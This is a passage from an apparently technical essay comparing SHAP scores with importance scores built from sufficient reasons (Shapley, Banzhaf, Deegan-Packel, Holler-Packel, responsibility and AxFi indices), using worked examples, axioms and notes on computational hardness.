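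Combining the two ideas produces I4. The four-feature classifier above extends to any larger number of features and produces I5. It requires the last feature to be 1 and exactly one of the others to be 0.

The paper also gives lower bounds on how many functions have each issue. For I1 with n features, the bound is 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) − (n + 3). For n = 4 this is 249, far below the true number of 65,320. For n = 10 it is about 2⁵¹² out of 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, a tiny fraction. The bounds prove that the number of affected functions grows without limit, but they give almost no information about how common such functions are among larger classifiers.

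### Averages of class numbers

Some striking counterexamples have a different cause. Létoffé and colleagues work through one from 2024 with three features, the third of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The class is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the class is 0 for four of the six inputs, 4 for one and 7 for one. For the instance (1,1,2), the only sufficient reason is {1}, yet the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1, about 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3.

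| Feature 1 joins | Average before | Average after | Contribution | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Feature 1 always brings the average to exactly 1, sometimes by lowering it and sometimes by raising it, and the weighted contributions cancel. More examples like this are easy to produce. In their paper with the decision trees, Huang and Marques-Silva leave the class numbers open, write the score of feature 1 as a formula in those numbers, and then choose numbers that make the score 0.

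If the class numbers are only codes, for instance for different illnesses, this is the renumbering problem described earlier, and the same-class game solves it. The probability of class 1 is 1/2 without feature 1 and 1 with it, so feature 1 scores 1/2 and the other two score 0. I think examples of this kind are good evidence against running SHAP on class codes, but not against Shapley values of a more sensible game.

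The Boolean examples still hold under the same-class game. With two classes, this game can only reverse the signs of the SHAP scores, so feature 3 still has a nonzero score in B and feature 1 still scores 0 in A. All the counts for functions of three and four features also stay the same.

### Models that predict a number

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) concede in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that the earlier examples could look artificial, and they extend the argument to models that predict a price or a probability. The average output of such a model is meaningful, so misleading scores can't be attributed to arbitrary numbers assigned to classes. For these models, a set of features counts as sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output within a small chosen distance of the predicted value.

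Their first example has two binary features and an arbitrarily large number α. The output is 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1 − 6α when x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α when x₂ = 1. For the instance (1,1), feature 1 alone determines the output and feature 2 is irrelevant, but feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0 and feature 2 has a score of α.

This model jumps from one value to another. A model is Lipschitz-continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, a property that researchers value because it limits the effect of small disturbances. The paper constructs a Lipschitz-continuous model with the same scores. With α = 1 and both features between 0 and 2, its output is

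x₁ + w · (x₁ − 1),

where w depends on both features. For x₁ above 1, w is 4 as long as x₂ is at most 1, and then falls steadily to 0 at x₂ = 2. For x₁ below 1, w is 0 as long as x₂ is at most 1, and then rises steadily to 28.

If x₁ = 1, the second term vanishes and the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. The average output is 0 when both features are unknown, 1 when only x₁ = 1 is known, 2 when only x₂ = 1 is known, and 1 for the complete instance. Feature 1 therefore adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 1. Smoothing the kinks with suitable polynomials gives models that can be differentiated any number of times, with the same result.

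The scores correctly explain why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0, but they are useless for finding out what keeps the output at 1. To find that out, one can again change the game, this time by explaining a function that is 1 if the output lies within 0.1 of the prediction and 0 otherwise. The SHAP scores are then about 0.95 for feature 1 and 0.01 for feature 2. This is still technically a case of I1, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone.

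### Evidence against the decision

The second premise therefore holds, even with sensible classes and smooth models. The first premise is more doubtful.

As the truth table showed, x₃ = 1 is evidence against B's actual class whether we know nothing else or also know that x₂ = 0. Once we know that x₁ = 1, x₃ makes no difference. The score of 1/8 averages over these states of partial knowledge. It is a reasonable measure of which class x₃ = 1 favors, but not of what guaranteed class 0.

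The first premise rules out answers of this kind for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class. Suppose such a classifier refuses an applicant even though one of her feature values favours approval. If this feature and some others together guarantee the refusal, the others guarantee it alone, because a less favourable value could not have helped her. So every feature value in favour of a refused applicant is irrelevant to the refusal, and under the first premise it must score 0. The woman with ten years in the same job could never learn from an importance score that the ten years counted for her. The premise therefore seems too strong to impose on every importance score. A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from a program, for example, may well want to know which symptoms count against it.

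In one such case, the meningitis tree diagnoses the disease in a patient without petechiae, the small spots of bleeding under the skin that can accompany it. There are two sufficient reasons for the diagnosis: age with area of residence, and age with the absence of vomiting. The SHAP scores are 0.357 for age, about 0.045 each for area and the absence of vomiting, and −0.143 for the absence of petechiae. Huang and Marques-Silva count this as a failure because an irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than two relevant ones. But the negative sign is correct, since the absence of petechiae is evidence against the diagnosis.

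Much of the problem with I2 and I5 comes from comparing absolute values. In the four-feature example, the irrelevant feature has a positive score and the three relevant ones have negative scores. The signs show that features 1, 2 and 3 moved the prediction towards class 0, and changing any one of them changes the class.

The signs are not always a good guide. Suppose a bank lends to people who have an income and also have savings or a guarantor. An applicant has a guarantor but no income or savings. Missing income is the only sufficient reason for the refusal. Huang and Marques-Silva compute the SHAP scores for this classifier and applicant, again assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

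| Feature | SHAP score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| No income | −0.417 | yes |
| No savings | −0.042 | no |
| Guarantor | 0.083 | no |

The missing savings have a negative score, just like the missing income. On average this is right, since people without savings get fewer loans. But this applicant has a guarantor, so savings would never affect the decision on her loan. If she treats the negative scores as a list of things to change, she may spend years saving money that won't help her get it. The first premise would prevent this kind of mistake, and here I find the case against SHAP scores convincing.

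### What a score of zero means

The opposite question is whether it is a defect that feature 1 in A, which is relevant, scores 0. It scores 0 because two contributions, 1/4 and −1/4, cancel.

Raskutti and colleagues also note that the null player axiom works in only one direction, so a score of 0 does not prove that a feature never contributes. They point out the same gap in Integrated Gradients, another popular attribution method. It adds up a model's rates of change along a path from a baseline to the instance, and positive and negative rates can also cancel. They know of no general condition that rules out cancellation in Shapley values based on interventions, but they do not claim that such cancellation is common in practice.

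So feature 1's score of 0 in A is the correct average of its contributions but summarizes them poorly. A simple safeguard would be to report the average absolute value of the contributions next to the score. With the Shapley weights, this average is 1/12 for feature 1 in A, and it is 0 only for a feature that never contributes.

A score of 0 for a relevant feature is not always a serious error, though. In both of the meningitis instances with I3, the patient has petechiae, which are sufficient for the diagnosis by themselves. There are three other sufficient reasons, and the feature with a score of 0 (the area where the patient lives) occurs only in the longest, which has four features. That makes it relevant by definition, but a doctor would lose little by ignoring it. Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it does not distinguish this feature from the petechiae.

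### The replies of Huang and Marques-Silva

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections, some of which had reached them as comments on their earlier papers.

One objection is that their notion of relevance is arbitrary. They reply that it comes from research on logical abduction in the 1990s. They also show that a feature that is irrelevant under their definition stays irrelevant when only the sufficient reasons with the fewest features count. The examples of I1 therefore still hold under this narrower definition, but those of I3 may not, because a relevant feature can become irrelevant.

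Another objection is that they tested only one version of the Shapley value, but their first experiments with baselines found even more violations. In the running example, with the baseline (0,0,0), B's relevant feature 2 scores 0 and its irrelevant feature 3 scores 1/2. No instance with three features is this bad in the average game.

Their most interesting reply concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that the classifier gives them a different class. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal change of this kind, meaning one from which no feature can be dropped. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the class or to change it.

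This gives relevance a clear practical meaning, but it is not independent evidence for the first premise. Without a limit on how many features may change, the minimal changes are the contrastive explanations, which always contain the same features as the sufficient reasons. The result is also weaker for changes to as few features as possible, which still never include irrelevant features but can also omit some relevant ones. The smallest change for A is to feature 2 alone, so it does not include feature 1, whose score of 0 is supposedly mistaken.

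The objection closest to the argument above is that SHAP scores and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them proves nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva say they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning that kept the extreme cases from misleading people. I think the scores do have such a meaning, which is the average effect of learning a feature's value. But Huang and Marques-Silva are right that advocates of the scores have promised more. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, for example, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Most readers would say that x₃ had no influence on B's class, since x₁ = 1 means that the classifier copies x₂. In the axiom's much narrower sense, a feature has no influence only if it adds nothing to any set of known features.

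### Several meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti and colleagues offer a way to make such disputes more precise. They use the term "null importance" for an exact statement of what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. For each method, they ask which null it targets and whether a score of 0 proves that this null holds. Different questions need different definitions of irrelevance, so they do not look for a single correct one.

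The table shows how some of their definitions, adjusted slightly for binary features and a single instance, apply to the two disputed features. The row on sufficient reasons adds the logical definition.

| Sense in which the feature is irrelevant | Feature 1 in A | Feature 3 in B |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier never uses it. | no | no |
| Changing it alone leaves this instance's class the same. | yes | yes |
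| By itself, it carries no information about the class. | yes | no |
| It adds no information to all the other features. | no | no |
| It occurs in no sufficient reason for this instance. | no | yes |
| Its SHAP score is 0. | yes | no |

The SHAP scores of these two features agree with the third row and contradict the fifth. They agree with the third row partly by chance. If a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, neither feature alone carries any information about the class, but each has a SHAP score of 1/4 or −1/4.

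The choice of meaning can affect people. Suppose again that x₁ in the running example is a protected characteristic. Both groups get class 1 equally often, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion that Raskutti and colleagues identify with the third row. But the decision on B is biased, as shown earlier, and an auditor who tested only for demographic parity would miss the bias.

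The first premise is therefore too strong a requirement for all importance scores, but it is reasonable for scores that are claimed to show which features determined a decision. SHAP scores do not support that claim, but people rely on it when they use the scores to decide what to change or to argue that a feature played no part.

### Earlier critics

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) write in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, a short version of the argument, that earlier critics of Shapley scores dealt with practical tools and did not look for fundamental limitations. This seems unfair to those critics. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that the choice of game can give credit to features that a model never uses, and Janzing and colleagues made a similar point on causal grounds. These problems, and the one in the 2020 critique with the product of independent features, would remain even if the tools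 computed Shapley scores exactly.

Huang and Marques-Silva compared Shapley scores with an outside standard, sufficient reasons. Earlier critics had mostly compared one version of the Shapley value with another, or with intuitions about what a score should be. Sufficient reasons are defined independently of any score, so one can count how often the scores disagree with them.

### Does the Banzhaf value avoid the problem?

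On A and B, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value for every feature, so it has the same two violations.

The general constructions also carry over. The guarantor adds a positive amount to the empty set and never a negative amount to any other set, so its average contribution is positive under any formula that gives the empty set a positive weight. The switch's contributions cancel in pairs, and the Banzhaf value weights both members of each pair equally, so the switch's score is zero.

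In the four-feature example, the Banzhaf values are even more misleading than the Shapley values. The irrelevant feature 4 scores 27/128 (about 0.21), and each of the three relevant features scores −9/128 (about −0.07). Its absolute score is three times theirs, compared with about 1.4 times under Shapley. The gap is wider because much of what features 1, 2 and 3 contribute comes from joint effects of three or four features, and the Banzhaf value gives these less weight than the Shapley value does. If the sufficiency game replaces the average game, feature 4 scores 0 under both formulas, while each of the other features scores 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf.

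## Importance scores built from sufficient reasons

In the sufficiency game, an irrelevant feature always scores 0, so the main complaint about SHAP scores does not apply. But the Shapley value of this game is one of several formulas that turn a list of sufficient reasons into scores, and these formulas can rank the same features very differently.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* motivates such scores with an example. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants to pay for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, there are three sufficient reasons for her approval: her age and loan purpose together, her credit score alone, and her bank balance alone. If the bank shows her only the first, she cannot tell whether her credit score mattered more than her age.

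### Five scores for the same reasons

Instance A of the running example has two sufficient reasons, {1,2} and {2,3}. Here are five ways to score its features.

- The **Shapley value** of the sufficiency game is the probability that a feature is the one that makes the known set sufficient when the features become known in random order.
- The **Banzhaf value** of the sufficiency game is the probability that a feature makes the known set sufficient when a coin toss for each other feature decides whether it is known.
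- The **Deegan-Packel index** gives every reason the same amount of credit and divides it equally among the reason's features. With m reasons, a feature's score is 1/m times the sum of 1/|S| over the reasons S that contain it.
- The **Holler-Packel index** is the share of the reasons that contain the feature.
- The **responsibility index** is 1/|S|, where S is the smallest reason that contains the feature. If there is none, the score is 0.

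| Score | A: feature 1 | A: feature 2 | A: feature 3 | Loan: age or purpose | Loan: credit score or balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Holler-Packel | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Deegan-Packel index gives each of A's two reasons a credit of 1/2, split equally between its two members. Feature 2 belongs to both reasons, so it scores 1/2, while the other two features score 1/4 each. The responsibility index gives all three features the same score because both reasons have two members, although feature 2 is necessary and the other two can replace each other. The Holler-Packel index does distinguish feature 2 from the other two, but it ranks the applicant's age equal to her credit score, even though her credit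 score was enough by itself.

Some of these scores have several names. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey independently proposed two of them in 2023. Their formal feature attribution is the Holler-Packel index, and its weighted form is the Deegan-Packel index. An earlier paper on naive Bayes classifiers called the Holler-Packel index the "hit rate". The responsibility index is the score Labreuche proposed for binary features. Some papers do not divide by the number of reasons, so A's Holler-Packel scores become (1, 2, 1) and its Deegan-Packel scores become (1/2, 1, 1/2). This does not change the ranking of features within an instance, but it matters for the axioms below.

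Voting theory offers many more indices. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, adapt two that use every sufficient set, not only the minimal ones. Both give credit to a set's critical features, those without which the set would no longer be sufficient. The Johnston index divides one unit per set equally among its critical features, which gives (1/2, 2, 1/2) for A. The Andjiga index divides one unit equally among all the sufficient sets, then gives each critical feature its set's portion divided by the number of features in the set, so A's scores are (1/6, 4/9, 1/6). Létoffé, Huang and colleagues also propose a coverage score, the share of all possible inputs that satisfy at least one reason containing the feature. For A, it is (1/4, 3/8, 1/4).

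The simplest index that Naudot and colleagues describe scores each player by comparing the full set with the set that lacks only that player. In the sufficiency game, this gives 1 to necessary features and 0 to all others, so A's scores are (0, 1, 0). They say that how to choose an index for a given explanation task is understudied.

### Axioms for counting reasons

One way to choose is to ask which properties single out each score. *Axiomatic Aggregations* does this for the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and responsibility indices, using the versions without division by the number of reasons. It considers every rule that computes scores from the list of sufficient reasons alone. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices both satisfy three properties:

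- Minimal monotonicity: if every reason that contains feature i in one case is also a reason in another case, i scores at least as high in the other case. If the reasons that contain i are the same in both cases, so is i's score.
- Symmetry: changing the order in which the features are listed does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature that occurs in no reason scores 0.

One more property, which fixes the sum of the scores, is enough to determine a unique rule. That rule is the Deegan-Packel index if the scores must add up to the number of reasons, and the Holler-Packel index if they must add up to the sum of the reasons' sizes.

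A illustrates why these properties determine the scores uniquely. Feature 1 occurs only in {1,2}, so by monotonicity it must score the same as it would if {1,2} were the only reason. In that simpler case, feature 3 scores 0 and features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so with the Deegan-Packel total of 1 they score 1/2 each. Feature 1 therefore scores 1/2 in A, and by the same argument so does feature 3. The total for A is 2, which leaves 1 for feature 2. With the Holler-Packel totals of 2 for the simpler case and 4 for A, the same steps give features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 1, 2 and 1.

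The argument extends to longer lists by induction. If some reason does not contain a feature, deleting that reason shortens the list without changing the feature's score. Features that occur in every reason are interchangeable, so they have equal scores, which the total then determines.

The two indices thus differ only in how much each reason counts. Counting each reason as 1 is natural, but counting a reason with five features as 5 is harder to justify without already having the Holler-Packel index in mind. The uniqueness theorem for that index is therefore a weak argument for using it.

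The responsibility index also satisfies symmetry and the null feature property, and it is the only index that satisfies both along with three further properties. First, a feature's score may depend only on the size of the smallest reason containing it, and a smaller size must never lower the score. Second, a feature whose only reason is that feature alone must score 1. Third, when several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature must not score more than the separate features did in total, and it must score exactly as much if together they form the smallest reason containing each of them.

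In the loan example, age and purpose each have a responsibility score of 1/2. If the bank recorded them as a single feature, that feature would be sufficient alone and would score 1, the sum of the two scores. Its Banzhaf value would also equal the sum of the original two, rising from 1/8 each to 1/4, as the merging condition for Banzhaf requires. Its Shapley value would be 1/3, while the original two sum to 1/6.

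### Why the scores cannot always add up to 1

*Axiomatic Aggregations* also proves that no rule can combine minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null feature property with scores that always add up to 1. Two small cases show why. If {1} is the only reason, feature 1 must score 1. If {1} and {2} are the only reasons, the two features are interchangeable and must score 1/2 each. But the reasons that contain feature 1 are the same in both cases, so minimal monotonicity requires feature 1 to have the same score in both.

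The Shapley values of the sufficiency game always add up to 1 and satisfy symmetry and the null feature property, so they violate minimal monotonicity. The Banzhaf value also violates it, since feature 1's value falls from 1 to 1/2 in the same two cases. The Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices violate it too when they are divided by the number of reasons.

Whether this is a defect depends on what importance is supposed to measure. An applicant whose credit score would have been enough by itself may see no reason to consider it less important just because her bank balance would also have been enough. But if importance means making the difference between a guarantee and no guarantee, the score's importance should fall, because a second sufficient feature makes the first one dispensable. A practical drawback of the versions that satisfy monotonicity is that their totals grow with the number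 of reasons, so an applicant with a thousand reasons will tend to have much larger scores than one with three, even if the features have similar roles.

Létoffé and colleagues use the name "minimal monotonicity" for a different condition, which compares two features of the same instance. If every reason that contains i also contains j, i must not score higher than j. This condition is much harder to reject, because j is present wherever i helps. All five scores in the table satisfy it, but SHAP scores do not.

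### Two lists with odd rankings

Létoffé and colleagues criticise two of the indices with examples. In the first example, the sufficient reasons are {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. In the second, one reason is {1,8}, and ten others each combine feature 2 with two of features 3 to 7.

| Score | First list: 1 | First list: 2 to 5 | First list: 6 and 7 | Second list: 1 and 8 | Second list: 2 | Second list: 3 to 7 |
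|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Banzhaf | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Holler-Packel | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Responsibility | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first list, feature 1 is sufficient alone, yet the Holler-Packel index ranks it below features that are sufficient only in groups of five. This is a serious fault in a score that people will read as importance. Long reasons can easily outweigh short ones in this index, since many long reasons may differ from one another in only one feature.

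In the second list, the responsibility index ranks feature 1 above feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues consider this wrong because feature 2 occurs in ten reasons and feature 1 in only one. This case is less clear than the first, because features 1 and 8 form the smallest set that guarantees the class, and Labreuche deliberately required a score to rank the members of smaller reasons first. But feature 2 is the better answer for someone who wants to know which features the guarantee most often depends on.

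They find it harder to fault the Deegan-Packel index in this way, but it gives a questionable result on their second list, where feature 3 gets more than twice the score of feature 1. The ten reasons with feature 2 are all versions of one condition, "feature 2 and any two of the other five", and the index counts each version separately. Feature 3 is easy to replace in this condition, while feature 1 has no substitute in {1,8}. The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank feature 1 well above feature 3 because they count how often a feature is decisive, not how many reasons include it.

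### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues use "corrected SHAP scores" for the Shapley values of games, mainly the sufficiency game, that avoid the known faults of the average game. Marques-Silva and colleagues call the scores from the sufficiency game nuSHAP scores, after their software for estimating them.

Across their papers, Létoffé and colleagues set three requirements for scores of this kind. A feature should score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores should not depend on the numbers or names used for the classes. And it should be possible to compute them when the classes have no order, as with different illnesses. The table also shows whether a score stays the same when computed from contrastive explanations.

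| Score | 0 exactly for irrelevant features | Independent of class names | Works with unordered classes | Same from contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score (average game) | no | no | no | does not apply |
| Shapley, same-class game | no | yes | yes | does not apply |
| Shapley, sufficiency game | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf, sufficiency game | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deegan-Packel | yes | yes | yes | no |
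| Holler-Packel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Responsibility | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last five scores meet the three requirements because renaming the classes does not change the list of sufficient reasons, and a feature occurs in that list exactly when it is relevant. The requirements therefore rule out the first two scores but do not help in choosing among the rest.

**Relevance.** This requirement is that irrelevant features score 0 and relevant features score above 0. The first part is certainly right for a score meant to show what guaranteed a decision. The second part is less obvious. The index that gives A the scores (0, 1, 0) fails it, but correctly identifies the features that could change the class by themselves, which is useful to know. The requirement is also weak, because it allows a tiny score for a feature that occurs only in one very long reason.

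Létoffé and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of independence from class names. The weak form requires the scores to stay the same when the classes are renamed. For example, an explanation should not change because a hospital has renumbered its diagnoses. The strong form also requires the scores to stay the same when classes other than the predicted one are merged with each other.

The strong form suits a patient who only wants to know what guaranteed her diagnosis, but it can discard useful information when the classes are ordered. Suppose a lender grades applicants from A to E, and one applicant gets an A. One set of features guarantees at least a B, while another leaves every grade possible. Neither guarantees an A, so the sufficiency game assigns both sets a value of 0.

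A score that depends only on whether the class stays the same does not require the classes to be ordered. But for a model that predicts a number, someone must choose how large a change counts as a different output, and the scores can depend heavily on this choice.

A small regression tree from the corrected SHAP paper shows how heavily the corrected scores depend on the tolerance, the largest change in output that still counts as "the same output". The tree's output is 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. For the instance (1,1), the ordinary SHAP scores are 0 and 1/4. With a tolerance of 0.4, feature 1 is the only sufficient reason, and the corrected scores are 1 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.6, fixing x₂ = 1 is also enough, because it keeps the output between 1 and 1.5, and the corrected scores are 1/2 each. A report of corrected scores for a regression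 model should therefore state the tolerance.

*Axiomatic Aggregations* proves that its three indices satisfy symmetry, while Létoffé and colleagues list the same indices as violating it. The results differ because Létoffé and colleagues' counterexample inserts an unrelated game into the formulas but still adds up over the classifier's sufficient reasons. Two features can then be interchangeable in the game but not in the list of reasons. Without the unrelated game, interchangeable features get equal scores.

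### Scores from contrastive explanations

Each index also has a version that uses contrastive explanations in place of sufficient reasons. For A, these are {2} and {1,3}.

| Score | From A's sufficient reasons | From A's contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) |
| Banzhaf | (1/4, 3/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 3/4, 1/4) |
| Deegan-Packel | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) |
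| Holler-Packel | (1/2, 1, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Responsibility | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1, 1/2) |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values must be the same in the sufficiency game and the contrastive game, because the two games are duals. The Deegan-Packel scores also agree, but only by chance. The responsibility index, rather than the Holler-Packel index, now reflects the special role of feature 2.

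The contrastive version of the responsibility index came first. Chockler and Halpern introduced it in 2004 as a measure of causal strength called "degree of responsibility". A feature scores 1 if changing it alone changes the class, 1/2 if one other feature must change too, and so on.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the three indices in the lower rows depend on the type of explanation, using the classifier x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)) and the instance whose features are all 1. The sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. The Holler-Packel index is 1 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2 when computed from the sufficient reasons, but 1/3 and 2/3 when computed from the contrastive explanations, which reverses their order. The Deegan-Packel scores for features 1 and 2 change from 5/12 and 1/4 to 1/3 each. The Shapley values are 7/12 and 1/4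 in both cases.

This is a disadvantage of the three indices, since most people would not expect the analyst's choice of explanation type to change which feature is more important.

### Sets that almost guarantee the class

All the scores so far treat a set of features as either sufficient or not. In the sufficiency game, a set is worth 0 whether one input or a million can still change the class. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva object to this in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. They think that if neither of two sets guarantees the class, the one that rules out more of the inputs that would change it should get more credit.

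The same-class game measures how close a set of features comes to being sufficient, but it gives irrelevant features nonzero scores. Huang and his co-authors avoid this by counting only some of the class-changing inputs. They call the resulting scores AxFi, short for "adversarial examples-based feature importance".

Let Y be a contrastive explanation, and let w(Y) be the number of inputs that have another class and differ from the instance in exactly the features of Y. Fixing any feature in Y rules out all of these inputs. With m contrastive explanations, a set S of features is worth

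v(S) = (1/m) · Σ w(Y),

where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations that share at least one feature with S. No input counts twice, since it differs from the instance in only one set of features. The worth of S reaches its maximum exactly when S hits every contrastive explanation, which means that S is sufficient. Sets that hit only some of them get partial credit.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values of this game have simple formulas. Both values are additive, so one can treat each contrastive explanation Y as a separate game and add up the results. In the game for Y, the first member of Y to join a set adds w(Y)/m to the set's value, and later members add nothing.

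In a random order, each of the |Y| members is equally likely to come first. The Shapley value of feature j is therefore

φⱼ = (1/m) · Σ w(Y)/|Y|,

where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations that contain j.

For the Banzhaf value, j adds w(Y)/m if coin tosses have left out all |Y| − 1 other members of Y, which has probability 1/2^(|Y| − 1). So

βⱼ = (1/m) · Σ w(Y)/2^(|Y| − 1),

with the sum over the same explanations. The shares 1/|Y| and 1/2^(|Y| − 1) are the ones that each player gets from a pure joint effect. That is no coincidence: a game that requires at least one member of Y is the dual of a game that requires all of them.

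### A worked example

Huang and his co-authors illustrate the scores with a classifier in which features 1 and 3 can be 0, 1 or 2 and feature 2 can be 0 or 1. The instance being explained, (2,1,2), has class 1. Any two of its three values guarantee the class, but no single value does. In the sufficiency game, each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2, so neither score ranks one feature above another.

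The contrastive explanations are also the three pairs, but they cover different numbers of inputs.

| Contrastive explanation Y | Inputs with class 0 that differ in exactly Y | w(Y) | w(Y)/\|Y\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | (1,0,2) | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | (0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 4 | 2 |
| {2,3} | (2,0,0), (2,0,1) | 2 | 1 |

With m = 3, the Shapley scores are

- feature 1: (1/2 + 2)/3 = 5/6
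- feature 2: (1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2
- feature 3: (2 + 1)/3 = 1.

The Banzhaf scores are the same, because |Y| and 2^(|Y| − 1) are both 2 for a pair. Feature 3 comes first because fixing it rules out six of the seven inputs in the table, compared with five for feature 1 and three for feature 2. The scores add up to 7/3, the average of the three weights. (The paper's appendix gives the sum as 1, which is true only if the weights average 1.)

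If every weight is 1, the Shapley formula becomes (1/m) · Σ 1/|Y|. This is the Deegan-Packel index, computed from contrastive explanations instead of sufficient reasons.

For binary features, the weights are always 1, because only the input that flips every feature in Y differs from the instance in exactly those features. So for the classifiers that most of this literature uses as examples, the Shapley version of AxFi is the contrastive Deegan-Packel index. For A, it gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The paper's software weights each Y by the proportion of class-changing inputs rather than their number, which gives less weight to larger explanations.

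### What AxFi leaves out

In the worked example, eleven inputs have class 0, but the table contains only seven. The other four are excluded because they differ from the instance in all three features, and changing just two would have been enough to reach class 0.

This restriction keeps irrelevant features at 0. In instance B of the running example, fixing the irrelevant x₃ = 1 rules out one class-changing input, (1,1,0). That input does not count because it differs from B in features 2 and 3, and changing feature 2 alone changes the class. B's scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0). In general, an irrelevant feature belongs to no contrastive explanation and scores 0, while a relevant feature belongs to at least one and scores more than 0.

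A drawback of AxFi is that it can rank a necessary feature below a replaceable one. Consider the classifier x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅)) with all features equal to 1. Changing x₁ alone changes the class, but changing x₂ alone does not. The contrastive explanations are {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {2,5}, so the Shapley version of AxFi gives feature 1 a score of 1/4 and feature 2 a score of 3/8. In the sufficiency game, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 11/20 and feature 2 has a Shapley value of 3/10.

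Fixing x₁ rules out 16 of the 23 class-changing inputs, while fixing x₂ rules out only 15. AxFi still ranks feature 2 higher because it counts just four of the 23, and three of those four involve feature 2. Using proportions as weights restores the right order in this example, with scores of 1/8 for feature 1 and 3/32 for feature 2. But the order reverses again if the alternative to x₂ requires five features instead of three.

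Huang and his co-authors use an abstract example with the same problem to show that AxFi violates the monotonicity condition that compares two features of the same instance. The contrastive explanations are {1} with weight 1 and {2,3} with weight 5, and the sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}. Feature 1 occurs in both reasons but scores 1/2, while feature 2 occurs in one and scores 5/4. AxFi satisfies the corresponding condition for contrastive explanations, under which i scores no higher than j if every contrastive explanation that contains i also contains j. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of the sufficiency game satisfy both conditions.

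The weights also depend on how finely the data record each feature. Suppose a bank replaces five regions with fifty postcodes, but its classifier treats all postcodes in a region alike. A contrastive explanation that contains the region then covers about ten times as many inputs, so its weight rises even though the bank's policy has not changed. Proportions reduce this effect but still depend on how many of the possible values would change the class.

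AxFi therefore suits someone who is checking how robust a decision is and wants to know which features to protect against small sets of changes. The Shapley or Banzhaf value of the sufficiency game is safer for an applicant who asks what decided her case, even though it gives no credit to sets that almost suffice.

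## Computing the scores built from sufficient reasons, and comparing them with SHAP

Switching from the average game to the sufficiency game gives irrelevant features a score of 0 but makes the scores harder to compute. On deterministic and decomposable circuits, SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but computing the Shapley values of the sufficiency game is NP-hard. For realistic models, programs have to estimate these values, and most published comparisons with SHAP compare two sets of estimates.

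### Why the new scores are harder

Létoffé and colleagues prove the hardness result with the earlier argument. If a score is 0 exactly for irrelevant features, computing it also decides whether a feature is relevant, and that problem is NP-complete for these circuits.

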